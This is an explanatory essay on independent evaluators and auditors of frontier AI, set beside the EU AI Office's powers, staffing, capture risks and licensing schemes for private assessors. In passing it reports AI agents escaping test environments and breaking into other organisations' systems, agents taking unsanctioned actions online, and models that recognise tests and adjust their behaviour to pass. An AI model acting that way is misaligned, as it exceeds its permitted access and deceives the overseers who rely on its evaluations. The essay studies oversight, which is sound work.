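# Third-party oversight of frontier AI as a complement to government regulators

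## What third-party oversight is and who does it

In third-party oversight of frontier AI, organisations outside both government and the AI companies judge whether frontier systems are safe and whether the companies do what they claim to do. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that run on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cut-off at one year behind the best performance on a broad range of capability tests. A developer is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A third-party assessor is an organisation, independent of both developer and government, that judges a developer's models, practices or claims.

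The field is small. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, put the number of organisations worldwide at a few dozen. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. Supporters still hope that many such organisations can make up for the limits of small public regulators, and that published information can let a wider public help with oversight. How well outsiders can do this depends heavily on the terms on which they work, which vary widely.

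### Who does the judging

A new model's developer is normally the first to evaluate it. Staff test it for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with biological weapons, and the company publishes some of the results in a "system card", a report released with the model. These employees know the model better than any outsider, but they work for a company that wants to launch it, and Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early.

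Developers often bring in outside help for their own assessments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, calls this "supplementation". For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test that the company lacks the knowledge to design itself. The specialist works as a contractor who contributes to the company's assessment but does not normally examine the company's conclusions.

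An independent assessor reaches its own verdict. It may check the developer's tests and reasoning, for example by re-running a test on which a model scored just below a danger threshold, or it may use different methods. Some assessors are more independent than others. METR, a prominent nonprofit assessor, reviews developers' risk reports but has also advised developers on their safety frameworks, the published policies on which risks a company tests for and what it will do at given danger levels. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as people who audit systems "on behalf of the companies that create them", which fits a contractor better than an independent judge.

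A government supervisor can demand documents, forbid a practice or impose a fine if the legislature has granted it the power to do so. Public bodies that test AI models do not necessarily have these powers. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested models under voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. In February 2025 the institute also authorised a private company, Scale AI, to evaluate models on its behalf, and let developers decide whether to share the results.

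### Four kinds of work

People in the field use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely. The activities are easiest to tell apart by the question each is used to answer.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. One example is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, one of the outside tests that OpenAI used for its GPT-5 model. A tester who gets a model to do something dangerous has proved that it can, but a tester who fails may not have tried the right thing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is also very hard to make sure results mean much outside the setting of the test, and evaluators worry that models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour to pass them. Mallen still thought the findings could be very meaningful, citing fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

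An auditor checks whether a developer's claims are true and whether its practices meet a stated standard, using evidence that may not be public. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest, the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception, though they concede that neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. They count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk from its own models among the first audits at the lowest level. Their long author list includes staff of METR and three other organisations that would benefit from more auditing, which is a reason to discount their enthusiasm somewhat.

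After something goes wrong, third parties can examine what happened and why. In August 2026, for example, METR published an investigation of how OpenAI's AI agents behaved in a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Public scoring compares companies, mostly on evidence that anyone can read. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, graded eight developers in its Winter 2025 AI Safety Index. According to Scripps News' *AI safety report warns industry is 'structurally unprepared' for rising risks* (2025), Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and Alibaba Cloud the lowest, a D-. Scorers can cover companies that would never admit an auditor, but they learn much less about each one than an auditor would.

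### What an assessor can see

The lowest level of access is to public documents. Anyone can read a developer's safety framework and grade it, as the organisation SaferAI does.

Once a model is released, an assessor can use it as any customer would and study its answers without the developer's help. METR tested the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025 and marked those reports "no company involvement".

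Access to unreleased models requires the developer's cooperation. OpenAI gave outside teams early checkpoints of GPT-5, which are saved versions of a model still in development, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Some assessors also get a "helpful-only" version, which has few of the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Otherwise, if a model refuses to explain how to culture a virus, the tester cannot tell whether it is able to, and the refusals may stop once somebody finds a way around the safeguards.

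Third parties can also be given access to a company's internal records and staff, in addition to its models. METR has read one developer's unredacted safety document, and could then tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Such access was still rare at the start of 2026. As far as Brundage and colleagues knew, the deepest private engagements had involved some non-public documents, the models' written reasoning, helpful-only models, private assurances from the company and a single staff interview.

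Short timelines also limit outside evaluations. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing the biological abilities of OpenAI's Astra model before release, but SecureBio got only four. The voluntary standard that SecureBio follows says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit the time available. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

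There is no agreement on how much access assessors should have. The Frontier Model Forum wants them to receive "only the minimum information necessary", to protect training data and model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned). Brundage and colleagues want access deep enough to satisfy a sceptic, and would guard against leaks with on-site work and strict confidentiality agreements. Both concerns are legitimate, but a developer that decides alone what information is necessary also largely decides what the assessor can find.

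### The main organisations

Eight names recur in discussions of the subject. The staff and budget figures below are approximate, and come from Brundage and colleagues.

| Organisation | Type | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) | Nonprofit, about 21–50 staff | Tests how well models act on their own and speed up AI research; reviews risk reports; investigates incidents |
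| Apollo Research | Private assessor, about 15–20 staff | Tests models for deception and for "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Specialises in "white-box" evaluation, which looks at the workings inside a model as well as its answers |
| Redwood Research | Nonprofit | Studies the risk that humans lose control of AI systems |
| AVERI (AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) | Research institute | Works on standards and designs for audits |
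| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Tests what models can do in biology |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Public body, over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year | Tests models before release; publishes a relatively large amount about its methods and findings |
| US CAISI | Public body, substantially smaller resources than AISI | Tests models before release; drafts guidance on measurement |

CAISI, part of the US measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has released draft guidance on automated testing for public comment (NIST, 2026). METR, Transluce, AVERI and SecureBio helped found the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. The forum issued the standard that SecureBio used in its Astra disclosure. The standard sets minimum operating conditions and includes questions about conflicts of interest.

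### From informal tests to public demand

Beth Barnes left her research job at OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should be developing tests for AI models. That year she founded ARC Evals inside the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. ARC Evals became independent in December 2023 under the name METR.

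METR's early work included tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, which it reported in March 2023. After some people took these tests for audits, METR wrote in *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* that it had not intended to claim "to be providing meaningful oversight or accountability". The tests were informal pilots or research collaborations under a non-disclosure agreement. METR had no right to reveal its findings outside the companies, and there was no formal expectation that they would inform a decision to release. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and did not have the final version, which OpenAI had improved in ways relevant to the dangers under test.

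Governments entered soon afterwards. The US and UK institutes released their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024. That month, nine countries and the European Union set up a network of such bodies. METR moved from testing models towards checking what companies say about them, and published its first review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025. By July 2026 this network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, had published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which calls third-party evaluators "crucial" to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

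Then, over the summer, AI systems repeatedly acted in ways their developers had not expected. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside his company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea. Later that month six companies committed, in a voluntary White House document, to work with an external auditor or evaluator. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the same evaluators had been working in a relatively quiet part of the industry two months earlier. Nobody had yet settled how to fund them, how much to show them or to whom they would report.

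### Five questions for any assessment

Five facts help show what an assessment is worth: who chooses the assessor, who pays, what the assessor can see, who controls publication, and what happens after a bad finding. The word "independent" is a poor guide by comparison.

The developer usually chooses the assessor, which allows assessor shopping, or picking whoever seems most likely to give a favourable verdict. Having someone else choose would not end disputes over whether assessors can be trusted. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good, many of whose members worry about AI catastrophe.

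Assessors can become dependent on the companies that pay them. The standard warning comes from accountancy, where Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for consulting for it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that small AI assessors are open to the same kind of dependence. Refusing money only partly solves this. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it does accept model access and tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models, and it has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies.

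An auditor can verify every document a company provides and still not know whether the company left any out. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and regard it as the core difficulty of high-assurance audits.

A private contract normally governs what a third party can publish, and outsiders rarely see its terms. The contract may give the developer a redaction right, which lets it remove specified kinds of information from the report. In 2023, METR could not publish anything without the companies' agreement. Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed account of a weakness can help an attacker, but readers still need to know who removed information and why.

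When an assessor finds a problem, the developer may fix it, as developers did when the UK and US institutes found safety problems in unreleased models. The developer may also do nothing, or be less willing to work with the assessor next time. An assessor that needs access to the next model therefore has a motive to soften its conclusions.

### Complement and substitute

Private assessors cannot substitute for government regulators because they cannot, on their own authority, do things the developer does not want, as regulators can. They need the developer's permission to get access, and if it refuses, they can only say so publicly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this. A law can require a company to admit an assessor, but the state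 then enforces that requirement and imposes any fines.

Third parties that complement regulators supply expertise, additional scrutiny and a second opinion, while regulators hold the power to act. Brundage and colleagues want most audits to be private, partly to avoid concentrating all oversight in one institution, but they would have governments set minimum requirements for auditors, accredit or supervise them, and punish negligent or misleading work. Many of them work for private assessors, so their view that a purely private system would be inadequate carries some weight.

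The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines the two in a weak form. Signatories must undergo independent external evaluation if they can find a qualified assessor. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a developer a presumption of compliance with the EU's AI Act. Many developers had signed by the start of 2026, though Meta had not.

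## Why a small public regulator can fall short

A regulator can compel a company to act, which a private assessor cannot, but it can still fail. Its staff may not understand the technology well enough, it may come to serve the industry it supervises, or companies may persuade politicians to weaken its rules. The European Union's AI Office is a good case to examine because it has unusually strong legal powers over frontier developers but few staff to use them. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, and enforces the AI Act's rules for "general-purpose" models, which include frontier models.

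### Powers and staff

Until 2 August 2026 the office could only deal with developers informally. Since then it has had three main powers, as Christoph explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). Article 91 of the Act lets it demand technical documents and other information. If these are not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code. Article 93 lets it order a developer to comply with the rules, reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also negotiate with the developer first and make the developer's promises legally binding.

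These powers are backed by fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring any model released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*.

Published staff numbers for the European Commission's AI Office differ, partly because they cover different parts of the office. Before enforcement began, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most people in that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday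 with a 36-person team* gave a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates frontier models. The two units that enforce the Act have 71 staff in total, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027.

Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. If the Commission fills every new post, the two units will have about 110 people between them, and some of them will probably work on other parts of the Act.

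The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, are the closest comparisons, although neither is a regulator.

| Body | Resources | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | About 125–140 staff, around 40 of them in the AI safety unit | Can demand documents and access to models, order changes and recalls, and seek fines |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year | No statutory power to demand a model; relies on developers' cooperation |
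| US CAISI | Substantially smaller than the UK institute | Tests models under voluntary agreements |

The UK institute's technical staff is more than twice the size of the EU AI Office's entire safety unit, but developers can refuse to give the institute access. The AI Office can require access but may have too few people to use it well.

### How the EU brings in outside experts

The Act addresses the staffing problem with a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026. Their experience includes frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew.

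artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) sets out the rules. Every EU member state must have at least one expert on the panel, no country may have more than three, and at least 80% must come from the EU and its close partners in the European Economic Area and the European Free Trade Association. This gives the panel a broad base. It also narrows the choice in a field where many leading specialists work in the United States or Britain.

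The panel's main power is the "qualified alert". A simple majority can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The panel must give its reasons and the relevant facts. An alert allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model and order measures, but does not require it to act. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model as a systemic risk, which gives the developer extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

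A third of the members, or 20 people on a full panel, can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The AI Office may refuse the request.

The panel does better than most private assessors on the five questions from the previous section. The Commission chooses its members and pays those who take on specific tasks, so developers do neither. Members must publish a declaration of their interests and may not take instructions from anyone. They publish their opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential business information. The panel's weak point is access, because it sees a developer's internal evidence only if the AI Office agrees to obtain it or appoints members to an evaluation.

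The general-purpose AI Code of Practice also brings in private assessors by requiring developers that sign its safety chapter to get outside evaluations of new models. A developer is exempt if it can show that the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. It is also exempt if it looks for evaluators early, for instance through a call that stays open for 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment. Because the developer runs the search and chooses the evaluator, the code does little to prevent assessor shopping. It does require the developer to include any available outside reports in the model report it sends to the AI Office, so the regulator can read them even when the public cannot.

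In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen calls the use of external experts a duty under the AI Act itself. That goes further than the Act's text, which requires evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) but does not stop a company from doing this work itself. The commitment to use outsiders comes from the code, which binds only its signatories. Christoph notes that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information.

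The office has other ways to extend its reach. It has invited bids to provide technical help on AI safety, including one contract for evaluating AI agents, as the European Commission explains on its help pages for the Act. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with developers, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). And it is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, which would make it less dependent on developers' claims, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

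### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

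Most of this first wave of requests seems to have had little to do with dangerous models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. The first required more than 30 companies to explain how they complied with copyright rules and to supply summaries of their training data, because they had neither published such summaries nor joined informal talks with the office. The second covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients of the second group, though Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included some of the most advanced developers.

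The Commission sent a second round of questions only to OpenAI and Anthropic, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Virkkunen said the questions were sent on 6 November, but Bloomberg's sources said October. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission received both companies' answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

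People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*) that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. Four months into enforcement, the Commission had fined nobody, and its spokesperson would confirm to Bloomberg only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

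The Act may not cover these incidents. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), the New York Times described the Hugging Face break-in as a murky area for enforcement because the agents escaped during testing, and the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Lawyers also dispute the Act's reach, as Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

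Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, disagrees, saying the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Both positions appear in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (The New Indian Express). The Commission has a reasonable case, since Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as use, but companies will probably contest the point if it opens proceedings.

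The pace is not unusual for EU enforcement. The Commission's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of that law taking effect, but Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission first fined X in December 2025, two years after it opened the case, and a frontier developer can release several generations of models in that time.

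### Expertise

A regulator's most basic difficulty is that the developer knows far more about its own models. A power to demand documents is most useful to officials who already know which documents exist and which matter. Virkkunen's account of the summer incidents shows how large the gap can be. Companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but she said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Even an honest company cannot give a regulator the full answer when it does not know what its own agents are doing, which Virkkunen said was sometimes the case.

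Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote in an open letter to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, for example on evaluation results and the amount of computing power used. Uuk, who summarises the letter, works for the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for strict AI rules.

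Recruitment is difficult partly because public bodies cannot match the pay at frontier AI companies. In 2025 the UK institute advertised research posts at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, which is generous for the British civil service. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of that year that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee.

Some specialists take the lower salary anyway. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the safety unit had attracted people from Oxford, Google and the UK institute. But the unit then had no permanent head, and the office had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the post had closed the previous December. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as adviser. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by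 the end of that year. The New Indian Express still put the total at around 125 after enforcement began, which, if correct, suggests the office had hardly grown.

Regulators can also act too slowly. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT, and gained its powers over general-purpose models more than five years after the proposal. Even getting access to a single model can take too long. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, following US export control orders. An unnamed EU official admitted that this could happen again, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express. More staff would not have solved this problem, because the obstacle was another government's trade policy.

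When a regulator lacks specialists, it may be tempted to let the industry do the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed aircraft makers to certify parts of their own designs, through employees who act on the agency's behalf. An FAA office of roughly 45 people supervised about 1,500 such employees at Boeing. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX under this arrangement. The aircraft's new flight-control software could push its nose down without a command from the pilots, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

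A congressional investigation concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software from the FAA, and that the delegation system created conflicts of interest. In a 2016 survey inside Boeing, 39% of the delegated employees who responded reported "undue pressure". Delegation made some sense for routine work, since the FAA could not have checked every component, but it left the agency dependent on Boeing for the information it needed to notice problems. Third-party assessors differ importantly from these employees because the developer does not employ them. However, an AI regulator that relied on them without being able to check their work could still depend on others for the information it needed to notice problems, as the FAA did.

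### Capture

A regulator with plenty of experts can still serve the industry it regulates rather than the public. The economist George Stigler made the classic argument for this in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), writing that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

Stigler argued that companies have more reason to organise around a rule than citizens do. A rule that costs each citizen a few dollars may be worth millions to each company in an industry, so the companies will pay to influence it, while most citizens will not find out about it. Politicians need votes and money, which an organised industry can offer in return for favourable rules. Stigler expected industries to ask for subsidies, fixed prices and especially barriers against new competitors. He supported the argument with American data on truck weight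 limits and occupational licensing.

Stigler's theory suggests that the largest AI developers might welcome expensive safety rules that smaller rivals could not afford. This is a reason for some suspicion when a leading company asks for regulation, but it does not show that the regulation is bad, because a rule can protect the public and also benefit an incumbent.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought that scholars had become too ready to see capture everywhere. They define it as a process that consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, through the intent and action of the industry itself. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore be able to show three things:

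- what the public interest required, in enough detail for others to dispute it;
- that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
- that the industry intended this shift and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it.

Companies can capture a regulator in the way Stigler described, by using rules to keep out competitors, or through "corrosive" capture, by getting rules weakened or removed.

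The EU delayed part of its AI Act after pressure from industry. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both general-purpose models and "high-risk" uses of AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. The EU later postponed the high-risk rules, by more than a year in most cases.

Carpenter and Moss would still ask for more evidence of capture. The Commission explained the delay differently, saying that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. Reasonable people can disagree about whether enforcing unfinished rules would have served the public. The rules for general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier developers, also kept their original dates. The evidence is compatible with partial capture but falls well short of proving it.

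*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande, is the most direct study of regulatory capture in American AI policy. They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what capture would look like and how companies might bring it about. The experts worried mainly about an absence of regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily. These concerns are closer to corrosive capture, in which industry weakens regulation, than to the capture Stigler described, in which companies use regulation to keep out competitors.

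| Channel of industry influence | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying and other direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture: influence over research and researchers | 10 |
| Information management: control over what policymakers know | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status: officials' deference to prestigious companies and people | 7 |
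| Media capture: influence over press coverage | 7 |

These are counts of expert opinion from a small sample, and they cannot tell us how often any of this works. 

Lack of expertise and regulatory capture can reinforce each other. Officials who depend on companies for information may come to see the problem as the companies do, even if no one has bribed or threatened them.

### Lobbying

Even if a regulator resists capture and stays loyal to the public, lobbyists can limit its oversight by persuading legislators to write weaker rules or give it a smaller budget.

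Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, calculated in October 2025 that the digital industry spent €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions and had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists. That is about twelve lobbyists for every person in the AI Office's two enforcement units, although many of the lobbyists work on other laws.

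TIME reported in 2023, for example, that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials on the AI Act, arguing privately that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. The text the European Parliament approved did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. But Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments, and legislators added separate duties for such models, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI influenced the result.

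OpenAI spent $260,000 on US federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and roughly $3 million in 2025. Anthropic spent a similar amount in 2025, while Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, spent more than $26 million.

Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light national rules in place of state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

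Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Leading the Future supported candidates from both parties, so the party totals show little about the effect of its spending. The election does suggest that heavy spending failed to keep AI regulation off the agenda.

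### How far the argument goes

Small public bodies can have technical expertise. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found through its own tests that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet, which it could not have done without skilled staff. The institute had recruited senior people from AI developers, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

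Regulatory staff who come from an AI developer, or hope to join one later, may share its assumptions or want to keep its goodwill. A regulator that refused to hire such people would avoid this risk but lose much of the available expertise. Publishing staff members' interests and limiting how soon they can move to a company they have supervised seem better than a ban on hiring them.

Spending alone does not prove influence either. Companies lobby hardest when they feel threatened, so a large budget may be a sign that strict rules are on the way. Some of the money also pays for arguments in favour of regulation, as Anthropic's donation did. The Commission has been willing to confront large companies, and in July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms, according to etailment. Its caution over AI may come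 more from fear of falling behind economically, and from Donald Trump's hostility towards EU technology rules, than from lobbying.

Private assessors face the same pressures, and sometimes stronger ones. They recruit from the same small group of specialists and may depend on the developers they judge. Members of the EU's panel must declare their interests publicly, whereas a private assessor may have no legal duty to do so. A company can also drop an assessor it dislikes, but not a regulator.

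Governments could license private assessors and withdraw the licence of any that became too friendly with the industry. In August 2026, California's legislature passed a bill along these lines, SB 813, which requires a state agency to certify verification organisations by 2028 (The Next Web, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026). The agency would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad assessor.

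## The proposal to license many private assessors

California's SB 813 grew out of an academic proposal called regulatory markets, in which government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses competing private bodies to achieve them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield set out the general model in a 2017 book. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, applied it to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Clark has a stake in the proposal because such a market would regulate Anthropic.

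### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that AI regulation suffers from two deficits. The first is technical, because legislators and officials struggle to turn broad goals into detailed requirements for a fast-changing technology. The second is democratic. If industry writes the requirements instead, companies end up deciding how much risk the public should accept in return for a benefit. Hadfield and Clark would leave the goals to government and the methods to private regulators, in five steps:

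1. Government sets the required outcomes. For self-driving cars, these could be a maximum accident rate or a broader principle, such as keeping public confidence in road safety.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, apply for a licence and must show that their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. Every company in the field must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch later.
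4. The private regulator writes detailed requirements, monitors the company and can fine it, under powers that come from their contract and from government.
5. Government checks the results and can suspend a poor regulator's licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it.

Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but are not supposed to compete on leniency, because all of them must reach the same level of safety to keep their licences. This only works if government can tell when a cheap regulator does not meet that level.

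Hadfield and Clark describe how a market might deal with the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. Government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed "red-teaming" company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A group of experts would award the licences, at first by applying a general principle, such as high confidence that the best known attacks cannot make the model useful to terrorists seeking certain toxins. They would decide what counts as high confidence, re-examine the licensed companies often, and add specific measurements as they learned more.

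The main reason for using a market is to attract investment. Developers spend billions making AI more capable, while far less money goes into tools for controlling it. Hadfield and Clark expect that if the law guaranteed customers for such tools, investors would fund them and engineers would leave AI companies to build them. They doubt that government engineers would have the same incentives to innovate.

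A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries. In one example, seven regulators check facial recognition systems for bias, and one uses panels of ordinary people, much like juries. A country that distrusts this method can refuse that regulator a licence and accept the other six. Companies would face fewer separate sets of rules, and governments would not have to agree on a single global standard.

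Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a market needs enough customers to support several regulators, which would be difficult if only two or three companies were developing a particular type of AI. Frontier AI is close to that case. They also suggest that government would find it easier to supervise five or ten private regulators than 1,000 AI companies. But there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, so licensing ten regulators would hardly reduce the number of organisations government must supervise, although each might be easier to supervise than a developer.

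Hadfield and Clark base their main warning on credit-rating agencies, which judged the safety of investments before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies had no formal government oversight, and the law shielded them from liability for their mistakes. Hadfield and Clark say that regulatory markets would fail similarly if governments did not invest in overseeing the private regulators, and that no design can make up for a lack of political will.

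### Fathom's voluntary version

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, adapted the idea in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers could choose whether to submit to an authorised private body, and those that did would be protected from tort lawsuits. Ball expects AI agents to let small teams do far more work, including governance, so he wants new organisations to try different methods instead of having one agency settle on a method early.

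Fathom, Andrew Freedman's nonprofit, turned Ball's proposal into model legislation and is now its main campaigner. Fathom calls the private bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Under Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a state consults the public and sets the desired outcomes, and licensed IVOs write the technical criteria. An AI company that meets the criteria earns a seal of approval, and the state could also give the company some legal protection. The state would revoke the licence of any IVO that lost its independence from the industry.

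Hadfield and Clark's market requires every developer to have a regulator, but under Fathom's scheme a developer that expects to fail can choose not to apply, so the public would learn little about the most careless companies. The reward for taking part therefore has to be valuable, but a generous legal shield weakens a developer's other reason to be careful, the fear of being sued. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad shield in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would avoid the problem of voluntary participation by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs.

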